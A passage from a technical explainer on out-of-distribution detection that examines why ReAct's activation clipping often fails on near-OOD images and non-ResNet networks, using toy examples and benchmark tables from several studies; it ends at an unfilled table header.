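The centre μ matters as much as the skew, and the original model gives ID and OOD activations the same μ. As a result, in the strongly skewed case, the mean OOD activation is higher than the mean ID activation both before and after clipping. Clipping only shrinks the difference from 0.281 to 0.186, and no choice of cap could reverse the order. A detector that scored images by their mean activation would rank most ID-OOD pairs the wrong way round with or without clipping. Real ID images tend to score higher because their activations match the weights of a particular class. The model leaves out this signal and describes only the disturbance that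 clipping reduces.

If OOD activations have a lower centre instead, the cap takes more from ID images, 0.042 against 0.018 in the table. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) make an assumption closer to this one in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, which introduced SCALE. They also use rectified Gaussians, but assume that the centre divided by the spread is higher for ID activations. The wider OOD distribution in the table fits that assumption, with a ratio of 0.71 against 1 for ID. The strongly skewed one does not, because its mean is 1.58 times its standard deviation before zero replaces the negative values. The assumptions in both papers allow OOD activations to be more spread out, but differ on the general level of those activations.

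Neither description holds in every case. Xu and colleagues checked the bell-curve shape with a chi-square test, which gives a low p-value when data fit a proposed shape badly. They took p-values above 0.05 as support, and their averages ranged from 0.083 for iNaturalist to 0.296 for ImageNet-1K. But a p-value above 0.05 means only that there was no clear misfit, and the lowest values came from iNaturalist and Textures, two of the sets on which Sun and colleagues had reported skew. Guglielmo and Masana compared the ratio of centre to spread in four standard combinations of network and dataset, and found a higher ratio for ID activations than for OOD activations in only one.

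### From activations to logits

A logit is a weighted sum of activations, so a loss in the activations changes it according to the weights. Suppose that clipping removes δ more from every unit on OOD images than on ID images. The logit for class k then falls further on OOD images by

δ · Σᵢ wₖᵢ

where wₖᵢ is the weight that class k gives to unit i. If the weights for a class add up to a positive number, its logit falls more on OOD images, as the argument requires. If they add up to a negative number, the effect reverses. In the toy classifier used earlier to compare the three scores, the weights add up to 2 for sea lion but −1 for bagel and −2 for mushroom.

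Sun and colleagues deal with this by adding the same positive constant to every weight until all the sums are positive. As they point out, this changes neither the class probabilities nor the predicted class, because every logit rises by the same amount, the constant times the sum of the activations. But the energy score rises by that amount too. Adding 2 to every weight in the toy classifier leaves the MSP of both images at 0.936, while the energy score goes from 5.07 to 15.07 for the sea lion and from 2.07 to 6.07 for the unfamiliar image. The step is therefore harmless for MSP, but it changes the energy score, which Sun and colleagues recommend, so their proof applies to a different detector when that score is used.

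The paper does say that positive sums are sufficient but not necessary, and that its experiments do not rely on them. It also reports, without figures, that adding the constant helps detection. That may well be true, but it is evidence for the altered score rather than the original one.

The proof also gives every unit the same extra loss, whereas ReAct was designed for images in which a few units spike. The effect of clipping then depends on which units spike. Take a network with a single class, weights (2, −1) and c = 1. An OOD image with activations (1, 3) has a logit of −1, and an ID image with activations (1, 1) has a logit of 1, so the detector can separate them. Clipping changes the OOD image's activations to (1, 1), which raises its logit to 1 and makes the two images indistinguishable, even though the weights have a positive sum and the OOD image lost more on average.

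This is probably not the usual case. The energy score depends mainly on the largest logits, and a class normally gets a large logit because it has positive weights for the most active units. Clipping those units lowers that logit. This is a better reason than the proof to expect the loss to carry through to the energy score, but it is only a tendency. Xu and colleagues use the same step from the ReAct paper in their analysis of SCALE, so their argument has the same gap.

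### From average scores to the ranking of images

Even if OOD scores fall further on average, detection need not improve, because AUROC and FPR95 depend on how individual images rank. Two groups of scores can have distant averages and still overlap heavily if each is widely spread. If both groups follow bell curves, the relationship is exact:

AUROC = Φ( (ID mean − OOD mean) / √(ID variance + OOD variance) )

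Clipping can therefore help by moving the averages apart or by making the scores less spread out, but the original argument covers only the averages.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* that limiting extreme activations reduces the spread of ID scores. Extreme activations are rare in training, and classifiers may handle them badly, which makes ID scores erratic. Developers set the cutoff using ID images alone, so erratic scores make it unreliable. Their method, BATS, uses a network's stored BatchNorm parameters to keep each value within λ standard deviations above or below its mean.

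For a normal distribution, limits at one standard deviation (λ = 1) reduce the variance by 48%, according to Zhu and colleagues' formula. The limits also change the mean, which they call bias. For activations that cannot be negative, the bias by their formula is 0.083σ, or 0.042 when σ is 0.5. This equals the ID loss in the worked example above, because the two formulas are the same when c = μ + λσ. Sun and colleagues treat this change as a small loss next to the OOD loss, while Zhu and colleagues treat it as a drawback of making scores steadier. If λ is very small, the bias becomes too large and the detector loses its ability to recognise OOD images.

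The theory behind BATS shows that the features vary less, but not that the final scores separate better. The evidence for better separation comes from experiments, in which BATS lowered the average FPR95 on the standard benchmark by up to 5.11 points compared with earlier methods.

Guglielmo and Masana provide more direct evidence. Their method sorts an image's activations by size and replaces each with the average ID activation of the same rank. To find out which changes matter, they also tested a version that lowers only the activations above the ID average for their rank. The table shows how this version changed the average energy scores and the AUROC.

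| Training data | Network | Change in mean ID score | Change in mean OOD score | Change in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | −0.63 | −0.09 | +1.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | −1.13 | −0.19 | +1.16 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | −1.62 | −0.22 | +1.01 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | −0.99 | −0.47 | +2.01 |

In all four cases, ID images lost more of their score than OOD images, contrary to the argument for ReAct, but detection still improved. On ImageNet-1K, the gap between the mean scores shrank from 4.85 to 4.31, but the standard deviation also fell, from 4.38 to 3.29 for ID scores and from 2.48 to 1.96 for OOD scores. With these numbers, the bell-curve formula gives an AUROC of 83% before the change and 87% after, close to the measured 84.0% and 86.0%.

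Unlike ReAct, this method uses a different reference value for each rank, so it also lowers small and medium activations that a single cap would leave unchanged. ReAct may well widen the average gap on the same network. Still, the experiment shows that detection can improve without a wider gap, so ReAct's good results alone are not evidence that OOD images lose more.

Raising activations can also help. A version that lowered no activations and raised those below the ID average for their rank improved AUROC on ImageNet-1K by 2.17 points. *VRA*, a 2023 paper that searched for the best way to reshape activations, also disputes the focus on high values and recommends suppressing abnormally low ones too.

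The averages in the table also cover very different test sets. On ImageNet-1K, lowering activations raised AUROC by 3.12 points on iNaturalist but by only 0.64 on SSB-hard.

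## Where ReAct fails: results on harder images and other networks

Later studies tested ReAct on near-OOD images and on many more networks than the two Sun and colleagues used for ImageNet-1K. With a standard ResNet-50, ReAct does slightly better than MSP on near-OOD images. But in a comparison of 26 networks on one near-OOD set, ReAct had a lower AUROC than MSP with 19 of the networks.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD scores

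Zhang and colleagues measured MSP, the energy score and ReAct on the same near-OOD and far-OOD sets. They used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. For the smaller training sets, they used ResNet-18 networks and averaged the results of three training runs. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Training data | OOD group | MSP | Energy score | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.02 | 75.89 | 77.38 |
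| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.23 | 89.47 | 93.67 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 | 82.50 | 81.87 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 | 90.86 | 92.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 | 80.91 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 | 79.77 | 80.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 | 87.58 | 87.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 | 91.21 | 90.42 |

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reprints the ReAct results from this benchmark, including the near-OOD score for CIFAR-100. The near-OOD datasets for both ImageNet training sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. For each CIFAR classifier, they are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes.

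On ImageNet-1K, ReAct's AUROC is 8.44 points higher than MSP's on far-OOD images and 1.36 points higher on near-OOD images. Clipping closes 40% of the gap between the energy score's AUROC and 100% on far-OOD images, but only 6% on near-OOD images.

The image sets are grouped by difficulty, so some drop in AUROC from the far-OOD group to the near-OOD group is expected, but the drop is larger for ReAct than for the simpler scores. ReAct loses 16.3 points, compared with 13.6 for the energy score and 9.2 for MSP. Most of ReAct's advantage over MSP on far-OOD images therefore disappears on near-OOD images.

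Even so, ReAct came second on near-OOD images among the 19 methods that Zhang and colleagues applied to the trained ResNet-50. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, reached 77.14%, 0.24 points below ReAct. ReAct also beat MSP on six ResNet-50 networks trained with other kinds of data augmentation, by 0.6 to 2.5 points on near-OOD images and 5.9 to 8.2 points on far-OOD images.

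On ImageNet-200, clipping raised the energy score's AUROC by 1.45 points on far-OOD images but lowered it by 0.63 points on near-OOD images, where ReAct scored 1.47 points below MSP. Guglielmo and Masana also report the average over all five sets, which rises slightly with ReAct and so hides the near-OOD loss. The OOD images are the same as for ImageNet-1K, but the number of classes and the network both differ, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

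The near-OOD loss on ImageNet-200 is also uncertain. ReAct's score had a standard deviation of 0.98 points across the three training runs, compared with 0.05 for the energy score. ReAct's gap to the energy score is smaller than its own standard deviation, and its gap to MSP is about 1.5 times that standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, ReAct trails MSP by 0.92 points on near-OOD images and 0.31 on far-OOD images, but its standard deviations were 0.61 and 1.41 points, respectively. These results are stronger evidence that clipping brought no gain than that it did harm.

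Zhang and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-T, on ImageNet-1K. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information across them. Both classified ImageNet-1K images more accurately than the ResNet-50 (81.14% and 81.59%, against 76.18%), but ReAct performed significantly worse on them. ASH, another activation-shaping method and the only one that beat ReAct on the ResNet-50, also performed significantly worse on the transformers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most detectors of this kind suit networks like ResNets because researchers designed them on such networks.

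### SSB-hard and NINCO separately

The near-OOD average combines two sets that differ considerably in difficulty. Mondal and colleagues report ReAct's scores on each set for a ResNet-50 and for MobileNet-v2, the smaller of the two networks that Sun and colleagues used. They chose the clipping threshold in three ways, each using a different substitute for unfamiliar images: random noise, ID images altered slightly to mislead the classifier, and images from training classes that were left out when training separate copies of the network. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the three, in percent.

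| Test set | Group | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 72.5–73.2 | 61.0–61.9 |
| NINCO | Near | 80.5–81.9 | 72.3–73.5 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 89.9–91.9 | 84.5–86.8 |
| Textures | Far | 89.7–92.7 | 91.5–94.1 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 92.4–96.1 | 89.6–92.9 |

With MobileNet-v2, ReAct's AUROC is about 92% on iNaturalist but only about 62% on SSB-hard. MobileNet-v2 does about as well as the other network on Textures but is 11 points behind it on SSB-hard. A good result on far-OOD images is therefore a poor predictor of how a network will do on near-OOD images.

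Changing the stand-in changed the SSB-hard scores by less than a point on either network, so none of the three thresholds solved the problem. Other detectors also have this problem. Mondal and colleagues tested four others with MobileNet-v2, and none exceeded 63% on SSB-hard. These scores do not include the unclipped energy score, so they don't show whether clipping itself helped or harmed detection on that network.

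### Twenty-six networks on NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons across networks, testing ReAct on the 64 classes of NINCO with 26 networks, including transformers and ResNets. All were classifiers for ImageNet-1K, but 14 had first trained on a larger collection of images, a step called pretraining. In most cases that collection was ImageNet-21K, which has 21,843 classes.

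Their tables list ReAct as "E+R", for energy plus ReAct. They set the threshold so that only 1% of the activations on training images exceed it (p = 99), whereas Sun and colleagues clipped 10%. The FPR95 and AUROC for each network are averages of the separate values for the 64 NINCO classes, so each class counts equally.

The first table covers the 12 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Its rows are sorted by ReAct's AUROC relative to MSP, from best to worst, and all values are percentages. The number 224 or 384 in a network's name is the width of the input image in pixels.

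| Network | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: energy | FPR95: ReAct | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: energy | AUROC: ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384 | 69.5 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 69.9 | 72.2 | 68.8 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 75.1 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 65.3 | 74.5 | 69.6 | 81.8 | 71.8 | 79.0 |
| BiT-s | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 80.1 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
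| XCiT-M, distilled | 68.3 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 82.7 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| XCiT-M | 72.7 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| DeiT3-B-224 | 70.3 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.8 | 81.5 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 97.4 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| DeiT3-B-384 | 67.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 66.6 | 61.8 |

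ReAct has a higher AUROC than MSP with only one of these 12 networks, ViT-B-384. The average AUROC across all 12 is 80.8% for MSP, 72.7% for the energy score and 74.7% for ReAct.

The second table covers the 14 networks with pretraining. CLIP networks first learned to match images with captions, using data from OpenAI or the public LAION-2B collection. Two of them then trained on ImageNet-12K, a large part of ImageNet-21K. JFT-300M is another large image collection.

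| Network | Pretraining | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: energy | FPR95: ReAct | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: energy | AUROC: ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384 | ImageNet-21K | 51.9 | 36.9 | 38.5 | 87.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 |
| ViT-B-224 | ImageNet-21K | 58.0 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 85.5 | 90.8 | 90.1 |
| BiT-m | ImageNet-21K | 67.8 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.8 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.1 | 40.0 | 37.4 | 86.3 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
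| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-21K | 54.7 | 45.4 | 44.1 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 47.2 | 43.3 | 40.5 | 87.9 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| DeiT3-B-384 | ImageNet-21K | 61.8 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 81.1 | 74.9 | 80.7 |
| ViT-B-384 | CLIP (OpenAI), ImageNet-12K | 48.8 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| DeiT3-B-224 | ImageNet-21K | 64.8 | 58.1 | 55.2 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 63.2 | 61.5 | 61.7 | 83.6 | 78.6 | 81.1 |
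| ViT-B-384 | CLIP (LAION), ImageNet-12K | 50.2 | 50.3 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 83.4 |
| ViT-B-384 | CLIP (LAION) | 61.9 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 71.7 |
| ViT-B-384 | CLIP (OpenAI) | 64.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 78.8 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | ImageNet-21K | 50.7 | 54.1 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 73.0 |

ReAct does much better here, with a higher AUROC than MSP on five networks and the same on a sixth. One possible reason is that many NINCO classes, such as the caracal and the bagpipe, also appear in ImageNet-21K, so pretraining had already included images of them. But Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K to those that don't, and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped.

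Whether ReAct beats MSP depends on the measure. By AUROC, ReAct wins with 6 of the 26 networks, ties with one and loses with 19. By FPR95, it wins with 14 and loses with 12. With the pretrained DeiT3-B-384, for example, ReAct lowers FPR95 from 61.8% to 51.6% but also lowers AUROC from 81.1% to 80.7%. It rejects more OOD images at the cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images, but the OOD images it still accepts tend to rank high among the ID images. A developer who plans to use that cutoff would therefore prefer ReAct on this network, but one who needs a stricter cutoff might not.

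ReAct's FPR95 is close to that of guessing on only three of these networks: the ResNet-50, DeiT3-B-384 without pretraining and the pretrained EfficientNetV2-M. Its AUROC is well above the 50% of guessing on every network, with a low of 61.8%. On the pretrained EfficientNetV2-M, ReAct's AUROC is 73.0%, compared with 86.3% for MSP.

Mondal and colleagues also tested ReAct on NINCO with a ResNet-50 but found a different AUROC, about 81%. Their network had different weights from the one Bitterwolf and colleagues used, which has an accuracy of 80.4%, about four points higher. The studies also set the clipping threshold differently, so the network may not account for the whole difference. MSP has an AUROC of 81.5% on the more accurate network, so the images are no harder for that network than usual.

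### Poor base score or harmful clipping

ReAct combines a base score with clipping, and either can be at fault. The energy score without clipping separates the two:

ReAct − MSP = (energy − MSP) + (ReAct − energy)

The first bracket is the effect of replacing MSP with the energy score, and the second is the effect of clipping. The table shows both effects on AUROC for eight of the networks, in percentage points.

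| Network | Energy − MSP | ReAct − energy | ReAct − MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.3 | −16.6 | −16.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-M, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | −3.6 | −9.7 | −13.3 |
| DeiT3-B-384 | −15.1 | −4.8 | −19.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −16.5 | +8.3 | −8.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | −15.0 | +7.2 | −7.8 |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | −0.5 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| BiT-m | +0.3 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
| ViT-B-384, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | +5.5 | −0.2 | +5.3 |

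On the ResNet-50, ReAct did worse than MSP almost entirely because of clipping. The energy score without clipping performed almost the same as MSP, and capping the top 1% of activations lowered its result by 16.6 points. Clipping was also the main reason ReAct did worse on the pretrained EfficientNetV2-M.

On ConvNeXt-B, by contrast, the energy score caused the poor result. Its AUROC was 64.6% without clipping, compared with 81.1% for MSP. Clipping raised it to 72.9%, recovering half of the loss. On DeiT3-B-384, both the energy score and clipping reduced AUROC, but the energy score accounted for three quarters of the loss.

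ConvNeXt-B is the more typical case. The energy score had a lower AUROC than MSP with 21 of the 26 networks. Clipping improved the energy score with 17 of those 21, but raised it above MSP only with the pretrained SwinV2-B. Across all 26 networks, clipping raised the energy score's AUROC with 20 and lowered it with six. ReAct therefore did poorly against MSP on NINCO mostly because the energy score was already weak with these networks.

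ReAct's two largest leads over MSP were on the pretrained ViT-B networks, but clipping doesn't explain them, because the unclipped energy score did slightly better on both. BiT-m and the pretrained SwinV2-B are better evidence for clipping, which improved AUROC by 3.3 points on BiT-m and 3.0 points on SwinV2-B.

These comparisons have two limitations. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same percentile for every network, and a different one might not have hurt detection on the ResNet-50. They also combined clipping only with the energy score. MSP with clipped activations might do better on a network such as ConvNeXt-B, where the energy score is much worse than MSP even before clipping.

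### The same networks on synthetic images

If clipping failed only because NINCO images resemble the training classes, it should still work on images that look nothing like photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with 400 images of each of 17 synthetic kinds, including plain colours, stripes and several types of noise. They suggest counting a detector as failing on a kind if it accepts more than 10% of those images at the usual cutoff.

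With the pretrained EfficientNetV2-M, ReAct can fail even on images that are not near-OOD. It failed on 14 kinds of image, while the energy score alone failed on four. Clipping raised the share of Gaussian noise images accepted as in-distribution from 11.0% to 91.5%. For images with each colour value of each pixel randomly set to zero or full, the share rose from 0% to 99.5%.

DeiT3-B-384 without pretraining shows the same effect in a milder form. The energy score passed on all 17 kinds, but ReAct failed on six. One of the six was photographs with randomly shuffled pixels, where the energy score accepted 7.0% of the images and ReAct accepted 54.0%. Clipping is not always harmful on such images. It reduced the number of failures from ten to eight with BiT-m, and ReAct passed on every kind with the ViT-B-384 pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

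*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) also suggests that the match between network and detector matters. It tested 21 detectors, including ReAct, on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained. An analysis of variance attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of OOD image, 10% to the network and 7% to the detector. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%. These figures cover all 21 detectors together, so they do not measure how sensitive ReAct is to the choice of network.

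### Differences between classes

An average over 64 classes can also hide large changes in individual classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the FPR95 for each NINCO class with two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViT-B-384 and ConvNeXt-B. Each cell below gives the FPR95 in percent for MSP, the energy score and ReAct, in that order. The eight classes illustrate the range and are not a representative sample.

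| Class | ViT-B-384 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Redbreast sunfish | 76, 5, 1 | 36, 7, 7 |
| French fries | 38, 39, 6 | 67, 56, 53 |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 67, 49, 22 | 72, 82, 82 |
| Windsor chair | 97, 25, 44 | 82, 25, 28 |
| Eastern leaf-footed bug | 37, 49, 71 | 35, 17, 16 |
| Pampas deer | 82, 60, 85 | 65, 32, 29 |
| Caracal (a wild cat) | 79, 73, 88 | 77, 67, 67 |
| Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo | 68, 95, 97 | 62, 84, 84 |
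| Average of all 64 classes | 52, 37, 39 | 47, 43, 41 |

With ViT-B-384, clipping changed the average FPR95 by less than two points, but it cut the share of French fries images accepted as in-distribution from 39% to 6% and raised the share of leaf-footed bug images accepted from 49% to 71%. Each of these classes has 67 to 100 images, so a difference of a few points means little, but these changes are too large to dismiss as noise.

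On the tree-kangaroo photographs, the energy score did much worse than MSP with both networks, and clipping did not help with either. ImageNet-1K has a class for wallabies, which look similar to tree-kangaroos. But similarity to a training class cannot fully explain the results for every animal in the table, because with ReAct, ViT-B-384 accepted 85% of the Pampas deer photographs, while ConvNeXt-B accepted only 29% of them.

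## Why images close to the training classes escape clipping

Sun and colleagues based their argument for ReAct on unusually high activations from far-OOD images and random noise. They plotted no near-OOD images. If an image that resembles a training class doesn't produce these peaks, clipping has nothing abnormal to remove, and their skew model predicts little benefit.

### How a fur seal can pass for a sea lion

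A Galápagos fur seal has the flippers, whiskers and general shape of a sea lion. A network trained on ImageNet-1K has units that respond to such features, because they help separate sea lions from the other 999 classes. Training did little to teach it to distinguish sea lions from fur seals, since no label depended on that difference. A photograph of a fur seal can therefore activate the sea lion units and produce a high logit for "sea lion" without any unusually large activations.

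The single-class network from the earlier example illustrates how clipping affects the scores. The cap is again c = 1, and the score is the sum of two activations. The last row is the unfamiliar image from that example.

| Image | Activations | Score without clipping | Activations after clipping | Score with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion (familiar) | 1.8, 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.9 |
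| Fur seal (near-OOD) | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Image with one outsized activation (far-OOD) | 0.2, 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2, 1.0 | 1.2 |

Without clipping, a cutoff of 2.3 accepts the sea lion and rejects the fur seal, but it also accepts the far-OOD image. A cutoff of 1.5 rejects the far-OOD image after clipping, but no cutoff can then separate the fur seal from the sea lion. The sea lion scored 0.8 higher before clipping only because of the part of its first activation above the cap, which clipping removes.

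More generally, if clipping lowers some ID scores but changes no near-OOD scores, AUROC cannot rise, because no ID image can move above an OOD image that previously scored higher. Reducing the variation in ID scores can help when OOD scores also fall, but it cannot raise AUROC here.

Real near-OOD images do not all behave like this seal. In the OpenOOD v1.5 tests, clipping slightly raised a ResNet-50's near-OOD AUROC, so it almost certainly lowered the scores of some images in SSB-hard or NINCO. A cap at the 90th percentile reduces about a tenth of the activations even in a near-OOD image whose activations are as ordinary as an ID image's. If clipping lowers the scores of both kinds of image equally, the gap between their scores stays the same. Clipping harms detection when the ID image had stronger activations and the cap removes that advantage.

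### Activations measured on near-OOD images

Much of this explanation is inferred from detection scores, because few studies plot activations for near-OOD sets. The direct measurements only partly support it.

Xu and colleagues tested how well a bell curve fits the activations, and both near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, came closer to ImageNet-1K than any far-OOD set did. The average p-value was 0.296 for ImageNet-1K, 0.262 for SSB-hard, 0.181 for NINCO, and 0.155 or less for each far-OOD set. However, the test concerns only the shape of the distribution, so two sets of activations can fit a bell curve equally well and still differ in how many values exceed the cap.

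Guglielmo and Masana sorted the activations of a ResNet-50 and found that five OOD sets, including SSB-hard and NINCO, had stronger top activations than ID images. So near-OOD images can have some excess activation to clip on that network, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. However, clipping helped much less on SSB-hard than on iNaturalist.

Wang, Vaze and Han trained a ResNet-18 on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation after each of its four blocks. Images of the other six classes gave nearly the same values as images of the training classes in the early blocks and differed only in the later ones. Some far-OOD sets showed the opposite pattern. Images of house numbers (SVHN), for example, produced very different activations in the early blocks but more similar ones in the later blocks. An image can therefore differ plainly from the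 training images and still produce fairly ordinary activations at the layer where ReAct applies its cap.

### Total magnitude and outsized units

ReAct treats high activations as a warning sign, but other research treats them as a sign of familiarity. Wang, Vaze and Han compared the feature magnitude of ID and OOD images, meaning the length of the activation vector:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₘ²)

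To make the comparison visible, they added a linear layer that reduces each vector to two numbers, trained it, and plotted every image as a point. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CUB, a bird photograph dataset. Some of the OOD images came from another dataset, such as Textures, and others from held-out classes of the same dataset, which is closer to the case of the seal. ID images tended to lie farther from the origin than OOD images.

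These plots show larger magnitudes for ID images in a trained two-dimensional projection, but they don't establish that the same holds for the 2,048 activations of an ImageNet-1K classifier. The CIFAR-10 result agrees with Guglielmo and Masana's finding that OOD images have weaker top activations there.

The two observations can also both be true of the same network, because total magnitude and a few outsized units are different quantities. Suppose that a network has ten units and c = 1:

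| Image | Activations | Magnitude without clipping | Magnitude with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ten of 1.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Far-OOD | One of 2.5, nine of 0.2 | 2.57 | 1.17 |
| Near-OOD | Ten of 0.8 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

The familiar image has the largest magnitude, but the far-OOD image has the largest single activation. Clipping reduces the far-OOD image's magnitude by more than half and does not change the magnitudes of the familiar and near-OOD images. Because the two OOD images start with almost the same magnitude, the effect of clipping cannot be predicted from magnitude alone.

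Sun and colleagues also averaged each unit over a whole dataset instead of measuring the length of one image's vector. The two measurements are compatible, and together they suggest a drawback of clipping. If ID images owe part of their larger magnitude to strong responses from the right units, a cap reduces that signal along with the disturbance. In the seal example, clipping lowers the sea lion's magnitude from 2.01 to 1.35 but leaves the seal's at 1.34.

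Logit measurements fit the view that a strong response to one class indicates a familiar image. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted the logits that a CLIP network produced for images from 100 ImageNet classes and for plants from iNaturalist. The average logit was similar, but the ImageNet images had a higher top logit and lower logits for the remaining classes. This comparison used a far-OOD set and a different kind of network, so it supports the general idea more than the case of the seal.

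### Familiar features at lower intensity

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Sparsity as a Key*. They studied a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, which summarises each image in a vector of 768 numbers before classifying it. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite that vector using 7,680 features, keeping only the 128 strongest active for each image. Such features tend to be easier to associate with particular classes than the original numbers.

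Oh and colleagues defined a class's core features as the 5% of features with the highest average activation on its training images. Different classes had almost entirely different core features. When the classifier labelled iNaturalist plants "plant pot", for example, the images activated the core features of plant pots but hardly activated those of rose hips, an unrelated label. Across all the classes, OOD images activated the core features of their predicted class less strongly than ID images did, and the activation was less concentrated in the few strongest features. Oh and colleagues found the same pattern on NINCO, in one of the few measurements of internal features on a near-OOD set.

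Oh and colleagues also compared the average feature profiles of the training classes. Those of the Eskimo dog and the Siberian husky had a cosine similarity of 0.939, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.032 for a Shih-Tzu and a passenger car. So even two classes that the network learned to tell apart can have very similar profiles. A fur seal's profile may therefore overlap at least as much with a sea lion's, since the network was not trained to tell them apart.

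If near-OOD images can be recognised by their weak activation of familiar features, an upper cap is unsuitable because it cannot penalise activations that are too low. However, the autoencoder's features are combinations of the network's activations, so some raw activations may still exceed ReAct's cap even when the features are weaker. Oh and colleagues also chose the core features because they were strong on ID images of each class, so almost any other group of images, not just near-OOD ones, would probably activate them less.

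Their detector compares an image's core features with the average for its predicted class. It divides each set of values by its total, giving proportions Pᵢ for the image and Qᵢ for the class, and computes

Divergence = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

A higher divergence means a less familiar image. On the ViT-B/16, divergence had an AUROC of 72.21% on SSB-hard and 85.74% on NINCO, compared with 63.10% and 75.43% for ReAct. These results support looking at the pattern of familiar features, but not at their intensity, because dividing by the total removes intensity from the score. A detector based on distances from the average activations of each training class did about as well, at 71.57% and 86.52%, without using sparse features.

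The same tests show that clipping can help detect near-OOD images on some networks. ReAct improved the plain energy score's result from 58.80% to 63.10% on SSB-hard and from 66.02% to 75.43% on NINCO. But the energy score started so low that MSP still did better than ReAct, at 68.94% and 78.11%.

### Information that clipping cannot recover

A detector can also miss a new class because the network barely represents what is new about it. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies caused by new features that the pretrained network captures poorly. Its method treats these features as unexplained parts of the image, and counting them reduced the number of missed anomalies. The seal's distinguishing feature, for example, might be its coat. If no unit responds to the difference between the two animals' coats, adjusting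 the activations cannot recover that difference.

The information may also reach the penultimate activations but disappear in the final layer. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, suggest that small learned weights help to distinguish the known classes but discard information that could separate known from unknown ones. For example, if a unit responds to a fur seal's coat with an activation of 0.9 and its weight for "sea lion" is 0.05, it adds only 0.045 to the "sea lion" logit. ReAct doesn't change this contribution, because the activation is below the cap and the weights stay the same. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that their detector needed the features from both before and after this weighting to perform well.

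### New classes compared with new styles

Near-OOD tests are informative partly because their ID and OOD images look more alike. Wang, Vaze and Han tested semantic and covariate shift separately, using ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet-1K and the CUB bird dataset. For semantic shift, they used held-out classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), divided into an easy set and a hard set closer to the training classes.

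Three datasets were used to test covariate shift. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Waterbirds contains familiar birds on new backgrounds. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs, in percent.

| Test set | Shift | MSP | Energy score | Energy score with ReAct |
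|---|---|---|---|---|
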